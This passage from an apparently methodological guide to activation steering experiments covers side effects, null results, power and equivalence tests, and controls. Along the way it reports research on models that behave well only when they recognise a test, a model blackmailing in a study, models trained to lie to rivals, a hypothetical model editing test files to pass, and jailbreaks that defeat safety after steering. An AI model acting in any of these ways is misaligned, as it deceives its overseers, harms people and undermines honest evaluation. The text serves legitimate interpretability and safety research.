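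The same doubt applies to a common safety check, which compares a vector with the refusal direction. Ong and colleagues found no sign that vectors closer to the refusal direction made their models refuse more. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found the opposite in five of six models. When they added text that tries to force the start of the answer, similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variance in how a vector changed the share of harmful requests the model answered. Ong and colleagues instead scored how strictly models treated borderline requests, without any attack. Similarity to a direction may predict behaviour well only when the model is near the boundary between refusing and complying.

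### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict the matrix without steering. They collected 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary outputs per model and trained a probe for each behaviour at a layer four to five layers after the one they steered. They also fitted a linear map W that predicts the activations at that later layer from those at the steered layer. Their forecast of how vector i changes behaviour j is

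(W v_i) · r_j

where r_j is the probe's weights. The map carries the vector forward through the layers, and the probe then reads how much of the behaviour has arrived. Using a steering vector for one behaviour and a probe for the other lets the forecast differ between the two orders.

The forecast was tested on behaviours whose measured effects had been left out. Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right for 68% to 78%, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. However, cosine similarity got the sign right for 66% to 75% of the effects it predicted to be largest, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The forecast was better than cosine similarity at ranking a vector's effects from most negative to most positive. Even so, its correlation with the measured ranking was only 0.35 to 0.39, whereas remeasuring the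 matrix would give a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9.

The forecast flagged only about a fifth of the largest 10% of side effects, but it gave the right sign for at least 90% of those it flagged. The size of a side effect depended mostly on the behaviour measured, and some behaviours change under almost any steering vector. Ranking behaviours by their average sensitivity identified the largest effects better than the forecast did, but this ranking requires data from steered models.

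A forecast like this can help a researcher choose the side questions for a single experiment and commit to them before steering, but it can't replace asking them. Initiative and the use of examples belong on most lists of side questions because so many vectors changed them.

### Three kinds of specificity

A steering vector is specific if it changes the target construct and nothing else. Few researchers can generate 128,000 outputs per model to measure this, but a judge can compare pairs of outputs instead. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) steered a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. A judge compared each report with the one the unsteered model wrote for the same X-ray. It gave one score from 0 to 1 for how much the steered concept had changed, and another for how much other significant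 content had changed. Steering sometimes changed only the concept, sometimes only other content, sometimes both and sometimes neither.

A single off-target score treats all side effects alike, although some matter much more than others. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- General specificity means that unrelated abilities survive, such as fluency, general knowledge and arithmetic.
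- Control specificity means that closely related behaviours survive, the ones a careless intervention would be most likely to change.
- Robust specificity means that those related behaviours also survive in unusual or hostile conditions.

They tested this on overrefusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it sounds dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They steered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to comply with such requests. They wanted to preserve the related behaviour of handling harmful requests safely. To test robustness, they put jailbreaks (texts written to defeat a model's safeguards) in front of the harmful requests. The table gives the results for the difference of means. Safety is the share of harmful requests that did not lead to a harmful answer, according to a classifier.

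| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety, plain requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Knowledge and arithmetic scores hardly changed, and safety on plain harmful requests mostly held up. But safety under jailbreaks fell in every model, and without that test the vectors would have looked precise. The other four steering methods showed the same pattern. One of them removes the vector's component along a direction for justified refusals, yet it still lowered the 8B model's safety under jailbreaks by 25 points.

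Goyal and Daumé looked for the reason in Qwen's activations. Harmful requests preceded by a jailbreak lay close to harmless ones, so a vector that pushes harmless requests towards compliance also pushes these harmful ones towards compliance. Their evidence is a plot of two dimensions of the activations at one layer, which is suggestive but shows little about what later layers do.

In the calm experiment, general specificity would mean that the model still solves programming tasks that have an honest solution. A test of control specificity could check whether it still follows harmless rules, such as keeping to a file format. If steering toward calm makes the model slightly more or less likely to ignore any instruction, the effect on the forbidden edit isn't specific to breaking rules under frustration. To test robust specificity, the researcher could repeat both tests with an impatient user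 or a tight deadline.

Engineers also try to remove side effects by changing the model. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, trained a replacement for part of one layer so that steering would leave other behaviours intact. When they used a trained vector to steer Gemma 3 4B towards accepting correction, the model complied with 42% of harmful requests from three test sets. The replacement reduced this to 14%. This method is less useful for a psychological experiment, because the result then describes the altered model. Yu and colleagues also count only degraded behaviours as side effects. An experimenter has to count improvements as well, because a vector could lower rule-breaking by making the model a better programmer rather than by making it calmer.

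### Comparing steering with a prompt

Prompting is the strongest ordinary alternative to steering, and Yang and colleagues compared the side effects of the two. They tested 23 methods, including plain prompts and retraining, on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. The task was to bring a given concept into answers to ordinary instructions, with up to 500 concepts. They measured side effects in eleven ways, covering fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, social bias, truthfulness, jailbreaks and false refusals. For each method and strength, they averaged how much the eleven measures had worsened, as a share of each measure's range, and plotted this average against how clearly the concept appeared.

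Several activation steering methods expressed the concept more clearly than the prompt did, but all of these also caused more side effects. The strongest comparison came from *Steer Like the LLM*, with a trained method that varies the steering strength from token to token. In the larger model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the side-effect measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range.

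The table shows three methods in the smaller model, with prompts in English and four other languages. Relevance also runs from 0 to 2, and the loss is relative to the unsteered model.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Trained, from *Steer Like the LLM* | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

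Steering usually kept its effect on the concept when the language changed, but its side effects grew. Eleven of the 13 methods in this comparison reduced relevance more in the other languages than in English. Researchers who measure side effects only on prompts like those used to build the vector will therefore tend to underestimate them.

The overall ranking could depend on giving eleven quite different measures equal weight. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any method beat the prompt on both counts. When all weightings were equally likely, more than 99.8% of draws produced no such method. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, this share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

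This is solid evidence about mentioning topics in two closely related models. It is weaker evidence about traits and states, where Blas and colleagues found that well-tuned vectors usually outperformed a prompt. Yang and colleagues also steered both models at layer 20, which is more than three-quarters of the way through the smaller one, and difference-of-means vectors often steer weakly that late.

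An experimenter needs to compare a calm vector with a prompt such as "Stay calm" because the two are likely to have different side effects. If both lower rule-breaking, a side effect that only one of them has can't explain the shared result. The researcher should therefore ask the same side questions under both conditions to see which side effects differ.

If a steering vector for calm lowers rule-breaking but a prompt meant to induce calm does not, the prompt may have changed only the model's tone, or the vector may be working through a side effect. Calm scores from both conditions help distinguish these explanations. If the prompt raises calm as much as the vector does without affecting rule-breaking, calm is less likely to be the cause of the vector's effect.

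### Steering against evaluation awareness

The choice of control vectors matters especially in experiments on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model might behave well in a safety test only because it recognises the test. To check this, researchers can find a direction that separates prompts that look like tests from those that look like ordinary use, and subtract it while the model takes the test. If misbehaviour rises, awareness may have been suppressing it. Since late 2025, Anthropic has reported such experiments on its Claude models in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

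The choice of controls can change the conclusion of a steering experiment. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tests without steering and in 10% after the researcher subtracts the awareness vector, while random vectors of the same size leave the rate at 2%. With only these controls, the researcher would naturally conclude that the model had been behaving well because it recognized the tests. Now suppose that vectors for unrelated concepts, built in the same way and applied at the same strength, raise the rate to 9%. Then nearly all of the increase comes from steering along any meaningful direction, and very little is specific to awareness.

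Li and colleagues found that steering for traits with no obvious connection to refusal can change how often a model gives harmful answers. Without any attack, the rate usually moved by less than 15 percentage points, but steering Qwen2.5 14B towards "self-awareness" raised it from 4% to 42%. The vectors that made models less safe tended to point away from the refusal direction. Subtracting a vector for awareness of being tested could also make a model less safe if the test-like prompts used to derive the vector contained more dangerous requests than the ordinary ones, because this would remove some refusal along with the awareness.

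Li and colleagues found that removing the part of a vector along the refusal direction consistently reduced the vector's effect on safety. The same step would show whether an awareness vector works through refusal. But if the model refuses because it believes it is being tested, refusal is part of how awareness acts, and removing that part of the vector would hide a real effect.

A better control is to subtract the same vector on prompts that the model already treats as ordinary use, where there is little awareness of being tested to remove. The researcher can confirm that the model treats them this way by asking it or by measuring its activations along the awareness direction. If awareness was restraining the model, subtracting the vector should raise misbehaviour much more in the tests than in the ordinary prompts. A similar rise in both would suggest a side effect, such as weaker refusal.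 The ordinary prompts have to offer comparable opportunities to misbehave, and the unsteered model has to take some of them, because otherwise a rate near zero could hide a side effect.

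## Interpreting a steering experiment that changes nothing

Suppose the calm vector passes its manipulation check and the text stays coherent, but the steered model edits the tests as often as before. Calm may still affect rule-breaking, because a researcher would get the same null result (no detectable change) from a bad vector, from a good vector at a layer where it does nothing, or from too few runs. The table lists the main causes of a null result and a check that would detect each.

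| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The vector doesn't carry calm | Score calm during the task itself, and try a vector built from other texts |
| Wrong layer or tokens | Steer at other layers and tokens, using the calm scores as a guide |
| Dose too small | Raise the dose to the edge of the usable range |
| Floor or ceiling | Look at the unsteered rate, and at log-odds as well as counts |
| Opposite effects on different prompts | Compare the effect prompt by prompt |
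| Later layers undo the push | Measure the direction at later layers |
| The model corrects itself as it writes | Score each step of the answer as well as the outcome |
| No single direction carries calm | Swap in the whole activations from a calm run |
| Too few runs | Work out the power beforehand and report an interval |
| Calm doesn't drive rule-breaking | None; this explanation gains support as the others drop out |

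### How many runs a null needs

In the Gemma 3 12B blackmail study, adding or subtracting the "decision" direction barely changed the blackmail rate, but each condition had only 15 to 20 runs. Suppose that steering truly lowers the rate from 67% to 53%, which would matter to anyone trying to explain the blackmail. The usual formula for the number of runs needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

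where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting the effect if it exists, at 80%. Here the formula gives

7.84 × (0.221 + 0.249) / 0.0196 ≈ 188

or about 190 runs per condition. With 15 runs the power is about 12%, so a researcher who repeated the whole experiment eight times would expect to detect the effect once. Fifteen runs give 80% power only if the rate falls to about 22%. That is why the same study could detect the effect of calm, which cut blackmail to 13%, and would probably have missed a moderate effect of the decision direction. Smaller effects need far more runs, since halving the difference roughly quadruples n. A fall from 67% to 60% would take about 740 runs per condition.

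A confidence interval shows the same thing without assuming anything about the true effect. If 10 of 15 runs ended in blackmail both with and without steering, the observed difference would be zero, but its 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of 34 percentage points to a rise of 34.

### Showing that an effect is small

Even with many runs, a non-significant result means only that the researcher failed to detect an effect. To claim that steering does nothing of interest, the researcher has to show that any effect is smaller than some stated size, which an equivalence test can do. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter, and then runs two one-sided tests, one against a fall larger than the margin and one against a rise larger than it. Both tests are significant at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies between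 minus and plus the margin.

A smaller margin requires more runs. With a baseline of 67% and no true effect, a researcher needs about 190 runs per condition for an 80% chance of showing that steering moves the rate by less than 14 points, and about 1,500 for a margin of 5 points. The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the data, because almost any null result will pass if the margin is chosen to fit it.

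Few steering papers report such a test, but *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) does. Llama 3.1 8B answered each exam question from MedQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, ten times. Liu called an error "overthinking" when the model reasoned its way to a wrong answer on a question it got right in at least six of the ten attempts. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, against 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind, so the property was decodable, though only weakly. Liu then tried to correct the errors by adding vectors that pointed from wrong answers to right ones, in 29 settings that varied the method, layer and strength.

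Across 1,273 test questions, the main method changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −2.4 to +2.0. This falls inside the equivalence margin of ±2.5 points, which Liu had set at half the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The equivalence test passed narrowly, because an interval that wide fits inside the margin only if the measured change is within about 0.3 points of zero. Liu puts the power of each test at about 20%, so even if steering did nothing, a test of this size would fail to show it about four times in five.

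Liu argues that the 29 settings together are much stronger evidence, and calculates a probability below 10⁻¹⁵ that all of them would come out near zero if the true effect were 2.5 points or more. That figure seems to treat the settings as independent tests, but they share the same questions and model, and many of the vectors are related, so a flaw that spoiled one setting would probably spoil others. The sweep therefore amounts to far fewer than 29 separate experiments, though it is still good evidence that adjusting the strength of a fixed vector won't fix these errors.

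### Could the experiment have worked at all?

Katz and colleagues silenced a parietal area with a drug and got a null result, which is convincing largely because a second task, the positive control, showed that the drug had worked. Han, Kim and Jeon ran a positive control for steering, and it failed.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied puzzles in which Qwen3.5-4B reasons in writing about several candidate answers before choosing one. They wanted to know whether the model's activations just before it names a candidate also determine its final choice. They steered at layer 20 along the direction that most increased a probe's preference for a given candidate, with a dose 0.4 times the activation size. As a check, they predicted before the experiment that steering towards a different candidate at the point where the model writes its final answer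 would change that answer. It changed in none of 400 items.

The steering code had some effect, since the same steering earlier in the reasoning changed the next token in 20 of 400 items. But if steering can't change an answer where the model writes it down, its failure to change the answer from further away is uninformative. Han and colleagues therefore called the steering result uninterpretable. Without the check, they could easily have published the same data as evidence that the probe's direction plays no part in the decision.

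They also used a graded control for a probe that had found nothing. Before the model named a wrong candidate, the probe predicted its eventual answer only 22% of the time, against 19% by chance. To find how strong a signal the probe could detect, they added a known answer signal to the activations and retrained the probe. Its accuracy was then 98% with the signal at full strength, 32% at a tenth and 25% at a thirtieth. Any real signal was therefore weaker than about a thirtieth of the planted one, at least along the planted direction. A steering researcher can do something similar by weakening a vector that works until its effect disappears, which gives the smallest effect the set-up can detect.

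Liu's positive control was a refusal vector, run through the same code as the main medical experiments. On 50 borderline requests, the unsteered model refused 4, and the steered model refused 9 in the best setting. Seven requests drew more refusals when Liu steered towards refusal than towards compliance, and none drew fewer, a result with a probability of 0.008 by chance. The code therefore worked, but the control steered at layers 26 to 28 with coefficients up to 6, while the medical experiments steered around layer 16 with coefficients up to 3. Refusal may also be an easier target, because it is largely determined at the start of an answer, while a medical answer depends on hundreds of tokens of reasoning. Liu concedes that the control shows the code works but not that steering can work on a task as hard as the medical one, and knows of no multi-step reasoning task on which this kind of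 steering reliably works.

A good positive control uses the same layer, tokens, tasks and dose as the experiment it supports, and ideally produces an effect of similar size. For the calm experiment, the researcher could use gradient descent to train a vector that makes the model leave the tests alone. Because this vector is optimised on the behaviour itself, it provides no evidence about calm, but it is a good positive control. If even this vector can't reduce rule-breaking when added at layer 15, a null result from the calm vector there is very weak evidence that calm doesn't affect the behaviour.

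In Walsh and Barkett's test of the realization effect, the positive control was weak. They gave Gemma 3 4B 648 casino and investment prompts at each dose and asked for a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. For the control, they asked it to label each scenario as settled or still on paper. Steering barely changed its answers in either direction, and accuracy stayed close to 50% throughout. The control also used a direction built from a slightly different set of prompts, and some of its prompts contained the instruction twice.

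The measure of betting was also insensitive. The median change was zero at every dose, but the median is zero whenever fewer than half of the bets rise and fewer than half fall, so it would miss a large effect on a third of the prompts. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs at all five doses, including the negative one, which suggests general disturbance more than an effect of realization. At −50, 222 of the 648 replies also broke the required format of exactly two whole numbers, so the strictest analysis excluded a third of the data at that dose.

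### The wrong direction, layer or dose

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, claim that one state is present in the activations but has no effect on behaviour. They studied six states they call metacognitive, including awareness of being evaluated, confidence in one's own ability, and audience expertise. For each state they wrote 200 pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, such as "Explain to a PhD researcher" and "Explain to a 5-year-old", and trained a probe to tell the two framings apart. For audience expertise, the probe was 99% accurate in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 100% in a 235-billion-parameter one.

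They then steered along each probe's weights, with coefficients of −1 and +1. In the largest model, steering for effort changed a composite score of the answers by 1.13. Steering for audience expertise changed its score by less than 0.05, even though its probe had decoded it almost perfectly. They concluded that this state is "read-only".

The push may also have been too small. A coefficient of 1 on a unit-length direction is usually a tiny push. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical activation length rises from 83 at layer 8 to 860 at layer 40, so a push of length 1 would be about 1% of that or less. Qwen's activations will differ, and some of the other directions did work at this coefficient. But each direction was added at a different layer, so the same coefficient may have been a much smaller push relative to the activations for some states than for others. Probe weights also often steer badly,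 and the layer where a probe is most accurate is often a poor place to steer.

The test may also have been unsuitable. The probe for audience expertise was trained on general-knowledge questions, but the steering experiment used school mathematics problems, which leave little room to adapt an answer for an expert or a child. When Li, Bai and colleagues added all six directions at once on 16 factual questions, the score for audience expertise in the largest model rose by 0.85, the biggest change for any state in any model. With only 16 questions this could be noise, and one of the other five directions could have caused it. Still, this rise would be surprising if the state had no effect. The model does respond to its audience when the prompt names one, since the two framings produced very different answers. The null result shows at most that steering along this direction at this strength didn't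 reproduce that response.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) report a null like this more carefully in *Look Before You Steer*. They steered Gemma 2 9B along sparse autoencoder features related to refusal, raised the coefficient in steps up to 20, and recorded the smallest one that increased refusals by 10 percentage points. Only 2 of 75 features failed to reach this threshold at layer 20, but 46 of 100 failed at layer 36. They recorded these features as needing a coefficient above 20 rather than as inert. A coefficient of −20 had cut refusals substantially, which supports this reading. Their keyword classifier also caught only 57.5% of refusals, so a true rise of 10 points at any coefficient would have registered as about 6 and missed the threshold.

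*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports the most thorough dose sweep. A system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and lie to rivals. Jayabahu trained one version of Gemma 2 9B to do this with rewards and only instructed another version to do it. Probes trained on trials with both kinds of user could decode the true bit from the activations essentially perfectly, and Jayabahu used their weights as a "truth direction". Jayabahu then added this direction in 1,000 conversations with rivals at each dose to see whether the model would tell them the truth.

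In the instructed model, small doses did nothing. The share of truthful answers stayed between 21% and 23% across an eightfold range of doses, up to about 8.5% of the typical activation length. Jayabahu then extended the range sixteenfold. At layer 32, on the trials where the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers rose from 42% without steering to 52% at a relative dose of 0.69, and fell to 37% at a large negative dose. At layer 24, relative doses of 0.92 or more controlled the answer completely. At layer 40 of 42, the direction had no effect. So with the same model and direction-finding method, an experimenter could have reported no effect, a modest effect or complete control, depending on the layer and dose.

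Large doses can make a model's text incoherent, though. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Gemma's text collapsed at about 0.31 of the activation size, although those pushes were along single neurons' output directions. Jayabahu's model only had to choose between two permitted letters, so incoherence couldn't show up in the results. In a long programming task, a calm vector that needs a relative dose of 0.9 to have an effect would probably produce gibberish before reaching that dose. The researcher could then conclude only that the vector has no effect at doses that keep the text coherent.

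The researcher can check the vector before steering with it. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that across 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, steering was more reliable for those whose positive and negative examples separated well along the steering direction. In the calm experiment, the researcher can compute how far each calm and each agitated text lies along the vector. If the two groups overlap heavily, one would expect a null result whatever effect calm has. Liu's medical vectors look poor by this standard, since the spread within each group of answers was two to four times the distance between the group averages.

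Braun also built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. A second vector built from new prompts is therefore a useful but not fully independent check. If both fail, they may have failed for the same reason, for example because no single direction captures the construct.

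### Floors, and effects that cancel

The reward-trained model in Jayabahu's experiment lied to rivals in every test. Adding the truth direction left truthful answers at 0 in 1,000 at nearly every dose and never raised them above 2 in 1,000, even at a relative dose of 1.35. A count of 0 in 1,000 puts the true rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, but this close to zero, a large change in log-odds may change the rate very little. If the unsteered chance of a truthful answer was 0.001%, adding 2 to the log-odds would raise it to only 0.007%, and 1,000 trials would usually contain no truthful answers either way. When an answer takes one token, the researcher can avoid this problem by reading the model's probabilities instead of counting its answers.

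Jayabahu included a useful comparison. A second probe, trained only on conversations with allies, gave a direction that did move the model off its floor at comparable doses. In those conversations the true answer is also the one the model should give, so this probe may have learnt to read the intended answer instead of the truth. The failure of the truth direction is more informative because steering along another direction could move the model off its floor. The truth direction had less effect on what the model said, even though it read the truth more accurately.

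Effects can also cancel out in an average. At layer 24, large positive doses of the truth direction made the instructed model answer "1" on every trial, and large negative doses made it answer "0" on every trial. Large positive doses therefore made every answer truthful when the bit was 1 and false when it was 0, and large negative doses did the reverse. With about as many trials of each kind, the overall share of truthful answers would be close to 50% at both extremes, so a plot of that share alone would not show that the two doses produced opposite answers.

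Jayabahu suspected cancellation in the earlier, small-dose experiment and repeated it with the true bit setting the sign of the push. The results were identical, but Jayabahu pointed out that the check could reveal almost nothing, because the two versions were the same intervention when the bit was 1, and the model lied every time under both when the bit was 0.

Without a known variable like the secret bit, the researcher has to look for effects that vary between prompts, as Tan and colleagues, and later Braun, reported. For example, steering toward calm might reduce rule-breaking on tasks where the model panics, and increase it by as much on tasks where a little alarm would have made the model notice the rule.

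Effects measured on single prompts are noisy, so they will always appear to vary. To check whether the variation is real, the researcher can run each prompt many times, split the runs into two halves, and compute each prompt's effect in each half. If steering has the same effect on every prompt, the two sets of effects will be correlated only by chance. If it helps on some prompts and hurts on others, the prompts that benefit in one half will tend to benefit in the other.

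Liu's study shows that steering can change many answers while the average stays flat. In three conditions that Liu examined closely, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers, and the model shifted towards one option letter. In two of them, steering made two to nearly four right answers wrong for each wrong answer it corrected. A vector that changes many answers without improving accuracy calls for a different follow-up from one that does nothing.

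### When the model undoes the push

A vector can change the activations at one layer and still leave the behaviour unchanged, because later layers may reverse the change. Finlayson and colleagues' account, in which later layers pull displaced activations back towards natural ones, predicts this for any push too small to reach a new basin. Researchers can check for it by measuring how far the activations lie along the calm direction at each later layer, with and without the vector. The direction may change between layers, so a probe for calm trained at each layer is a better measure than the original vector. If the difference has mostly vanished before the model produces its output, the null result is evidence that the model resists this push, but it is only weak evidence about calm.

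The equivalent check for ablation is whether a probe can still decode the property afterwards. When Jayabahu removed the truth direction from the reward-trained model, its behaviour didn't change, but a new probe could still read the true bit perfectly from the ablated activations. Removing two, four or eight directions at layer 32 lowered the probe's score to between 0.59 and 0.61. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached 0.58, so some information may have survived even then. Jayabahu treated all of these ablations as uninterpretable, because an ablation that leaves the information in place can't show that the model doesn't use it.

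The model can also recover while it writes. Liu cites McKenzie and colleagues (2026), who identified circuits inside models that actively counteract steering, and Zur and colleagues (2025), who found that steering fails once a model has committed to a line of reasoning. In the calm experiment, a model steered towards agitation might start to edit the tests, remark that it isn't allowed to, and restore the file. Counting edited test files at the end would show no violations, but scoring every step would show that agitation changed the model's first move and that the model then corrected itself.

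A null result can also come from steering too late. If the model settles on a plan in its first few sentences, adding a calm vector later may change nothing, even if calm affects how the model plans. Comparing runs that start the vector at the prompt, at the first token of the answer and halfway through the task would show whether the effect depends on starting early.

After their steering check failed, Han and colleagues tried a stronger intervention, which they labelled exploratory. Just before the model named one candidate, they replaced its entire activations at layer 20 with those from just before it named a different candidate elsewhere in the same text. The model then named that other candidate next in 70% of items, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position and 0.3% when they added random noise of the same size. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of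 items, compared with 0.3% with no intervention.

This result has at least two possible explanations. The model may have adopted the wrong candidate and then corrected itself in its later reasoning. Or naming a candidate may have little to do with choosing it, since a model that considers every option names most of them anyway. Han and colleagues hadn't set a margin in advance, so they didn't claim that the final answer was insensitive to the swap. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by making the model answer immediately after the swap. If the answer then followed the swapped candidate, the later reasoning must have been correcting the error.

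### Codes that one vector can't reach

Adding a fixed vector shifts every activation by the same amount in the same direction. If calm lies along a curve, as the days of the week do in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, or if its direction depends on the situation, no fixed vector will raise calm everywhere.

Liu tested this by training a small neural network to correct the activations at layer 16. The network learned from the same examples of right and wrong answers as the vectors, but could apply a different correction to each input. It corrected 140 wrong answers and spoiled 104 right ones, which raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025). This suggests that the earlier null results partly reflect the limits of fixed vectors. The evidence is tentative, because a p-value of 0.025 isn't remarkable after the many other interventions Liu had already tried. The network might also have improved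 accuracy in a way unrelated to overthinking.

Liu also proposes that the null results occur because the overthinking direction overlaps with activations the model needs to answer correctly. Most of the direction was shared with directions for other kinds of error. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing ten random directions, one at a time, raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points. If the overlap is real, steering along the direction damages some answers while repairing others. Liu accepts that the data are equally consistent with the direction itself being a necessary part of correct reasoning.

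A whole-activation swap can show whether a steering vector missed something. The researcher takes the activations from a run in which the prompt made the model calm and puts them into a run in which it is agitated, at the same layer and a matching token. If the swap reduces rule-breaking and the calm vector doesn't, then the vector left out something at that layer that affects rule-breaking, such as a curved representation of calm or one that uses several directions. It could also be something other than calm, because the swap carries over everything that differs between the two runs. If the swap fails as well, the problem is probably the layer or the tokens, or calm may have no effect. In Jayabahu's experiments, swapping the whole activations reversed the model's answers every time, so the tested layers did carry something that determined them.

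### From "nothing happened" to evidence

The order of the checks matters, because a failure at an early one makes the later ones pointless. For the calm experiment, the researcher should:

1. choose tasks on which the unsteered model breaks the rule about half the time, and fix the margin and the number of runs;
2. confirm that the vector raises calm during the programming task, as well as in small talk;
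3. show that some other vector, added at the same layer and tokens, does change rule-breaking;
4. sweep the dose in both directions to the edge of the usable range, at more than one layer;
5. look at the effect for each prompt and at each step of the answers;
6. measure whether the change in calm survives to the later layers;
7. try a second calm vector built from different texts, and a whole-activation swap;
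8. run the equivalence test.

How strong is a null that passes all of these? Suppose that the researcher starts by giving even odds to two claims, that calm lowers rule-breaking from 67% to 53% or that it does nothing. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the first claim after a non-significant result is

(1 − d) / [(1 − d) + 0.95]

where d is the chance that the experiment would have detected the effect, and 0.95 is the chance of a non-significant result when there is nothing to detect. If the set-up works, meaning that the vector carries calm and the layer and dose are right, then d is the power. If it doesn't work, d is only the 5% rate of false positives. The researcher can't be sure which is the case, so d is an average of the two, weighted by how likely the set-up is to work. The table gives the probability that calm matters after the null.

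| Chance that the set-up works | 15 runs (12% power) | 190 runs (80% power) | 440 runs (99% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49% | 38% | 34% |
| 90% | 48% | 22% | 10% |

With 15 runs, a null result barely changes the researcher's confidence in the hypothesis. With 190 runs and a doubtful set-up, it lowers that confidence only from 50% to 38%, and 250 more runs in each condition help little. Raising confidence in the set-up from 50% to 90% makes the null much more informative, and only the first seven checks can do that. A single steering null therefore rarely justifies more than moderate confidence that the hypothesis is false, since few researchers could be 90% sure that their vector represents calm.

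A null result is also evidence only against the claim the experiment tested. If adding calm leaves rule-breaking unchanged, extra calm has no effect larger than the margin in these tasks. The model's usual level of calm might still affect its rule-breaking, and testing that requires an ablation shown to remove calm. The result does not carry over to other models or to tasks with other temptations.

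Further evidence is most useful when it comes from a method that can't fail in the same way. A prompt that makes the model calmer doesn't depend on the choice of layer or dose, so a null from both the prompt and the vector is harder to attribute to those choices. Measurements without any intervention help too. Walsh and Barkett compared matched prompts that described the same loss as settled or still on paper. The difference between the two prompts along the realization direction hardly predicted the difference in the model's bets (a correlation of 0.07). Their steering null is weak evidence on its own because the positive control was weak, but the near-zero correlation supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on the strength of steering.

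## Steering with several vectors to test whether constructs are independent

Suppose a politeness vector lowers rule-breaking about as much as the calm vector does. Calm and politeness may be two constructs that each restrain the model, or both vectors may change a single construct that the researcher has given two names. Steering with both at once can help distinguish them, but the result depends on the scale of measurement and on how the researcher combines the vectors.

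### The factorial design

A factorial experiment tests every combination of the manipulations. With two vectors, A and B, there are four conditions: neither vector, A alone, B alone, and both. If L is the log-odds of the behaviour in each condition, the interaction is

L(both) − L(A alone) − L(B alone) + L(neither)

This is zero when B has the same effect with or without A. If both vectors raise the behaviour, a positive value means they reinforce each other and a negative value means they weaken each other.

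Suppose the model shows a behaviour in 50% of tasks without steering and in 80% under either vector alone. The log-odds are 0 and 1.39, so if the effects are independent, the log-odds under both vectors together should be 2.77, a rate of about 94%. Adding percentage points instead gives 50 + 30 + 30 = 110%, which is impossible, so a researcher using that method would conclude that the vectors weaken each other whatever the model did.

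The choice of scale matters even when both scales predict a possible rate. If the baseline is 10% and each vector alone gives 30%, adding the two effects in percentage points gives a predicted rate of 50% for the combination, while adding them in log-odds gives 62%. An observed rate of 55% is a positive interaction in percentage points but a negative one in log-odds.

The same problem appears in real data from an experiment in which Panickssery and colleagues crossed a system prompt with a steering vector. The table gives the rates, in percent, for three of their behaviours, with the rate each scale predicts for the combination.

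| Behaviour | Neither | Prompt only | Vector only | Both, predicted from log-odds | Both, predicted from percentages | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 57 | 79 | 83 | 93 | 105 | 93 |
| Hallucination | 54 | 52 | 78 | 77 | 76 | 87 |
| Refusal | 78 | 95 | 86 | 97 | 103 | 92 |

For corrigibility, the log-odds prediction is right and the percentage prediction is impossible. For hallucination, the prompt and the vector reinforced each other on either scale, because the prompt had no effect alone but raised the rate by 9 points when the vector was present. For refusal, the vector raised the rate when used alone but lowered it when added to the prompt. Such a reversal is an interaction on any scale that keeps the rates in the same order, so it is the safest kind of interaction to report.

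Log-odds are the better default as long as each vector's dose-response curve is straight on that scale. If a curve isn't straight, a difference between the combined effect and the sum of the separate effects may reflect only the curve's shape.

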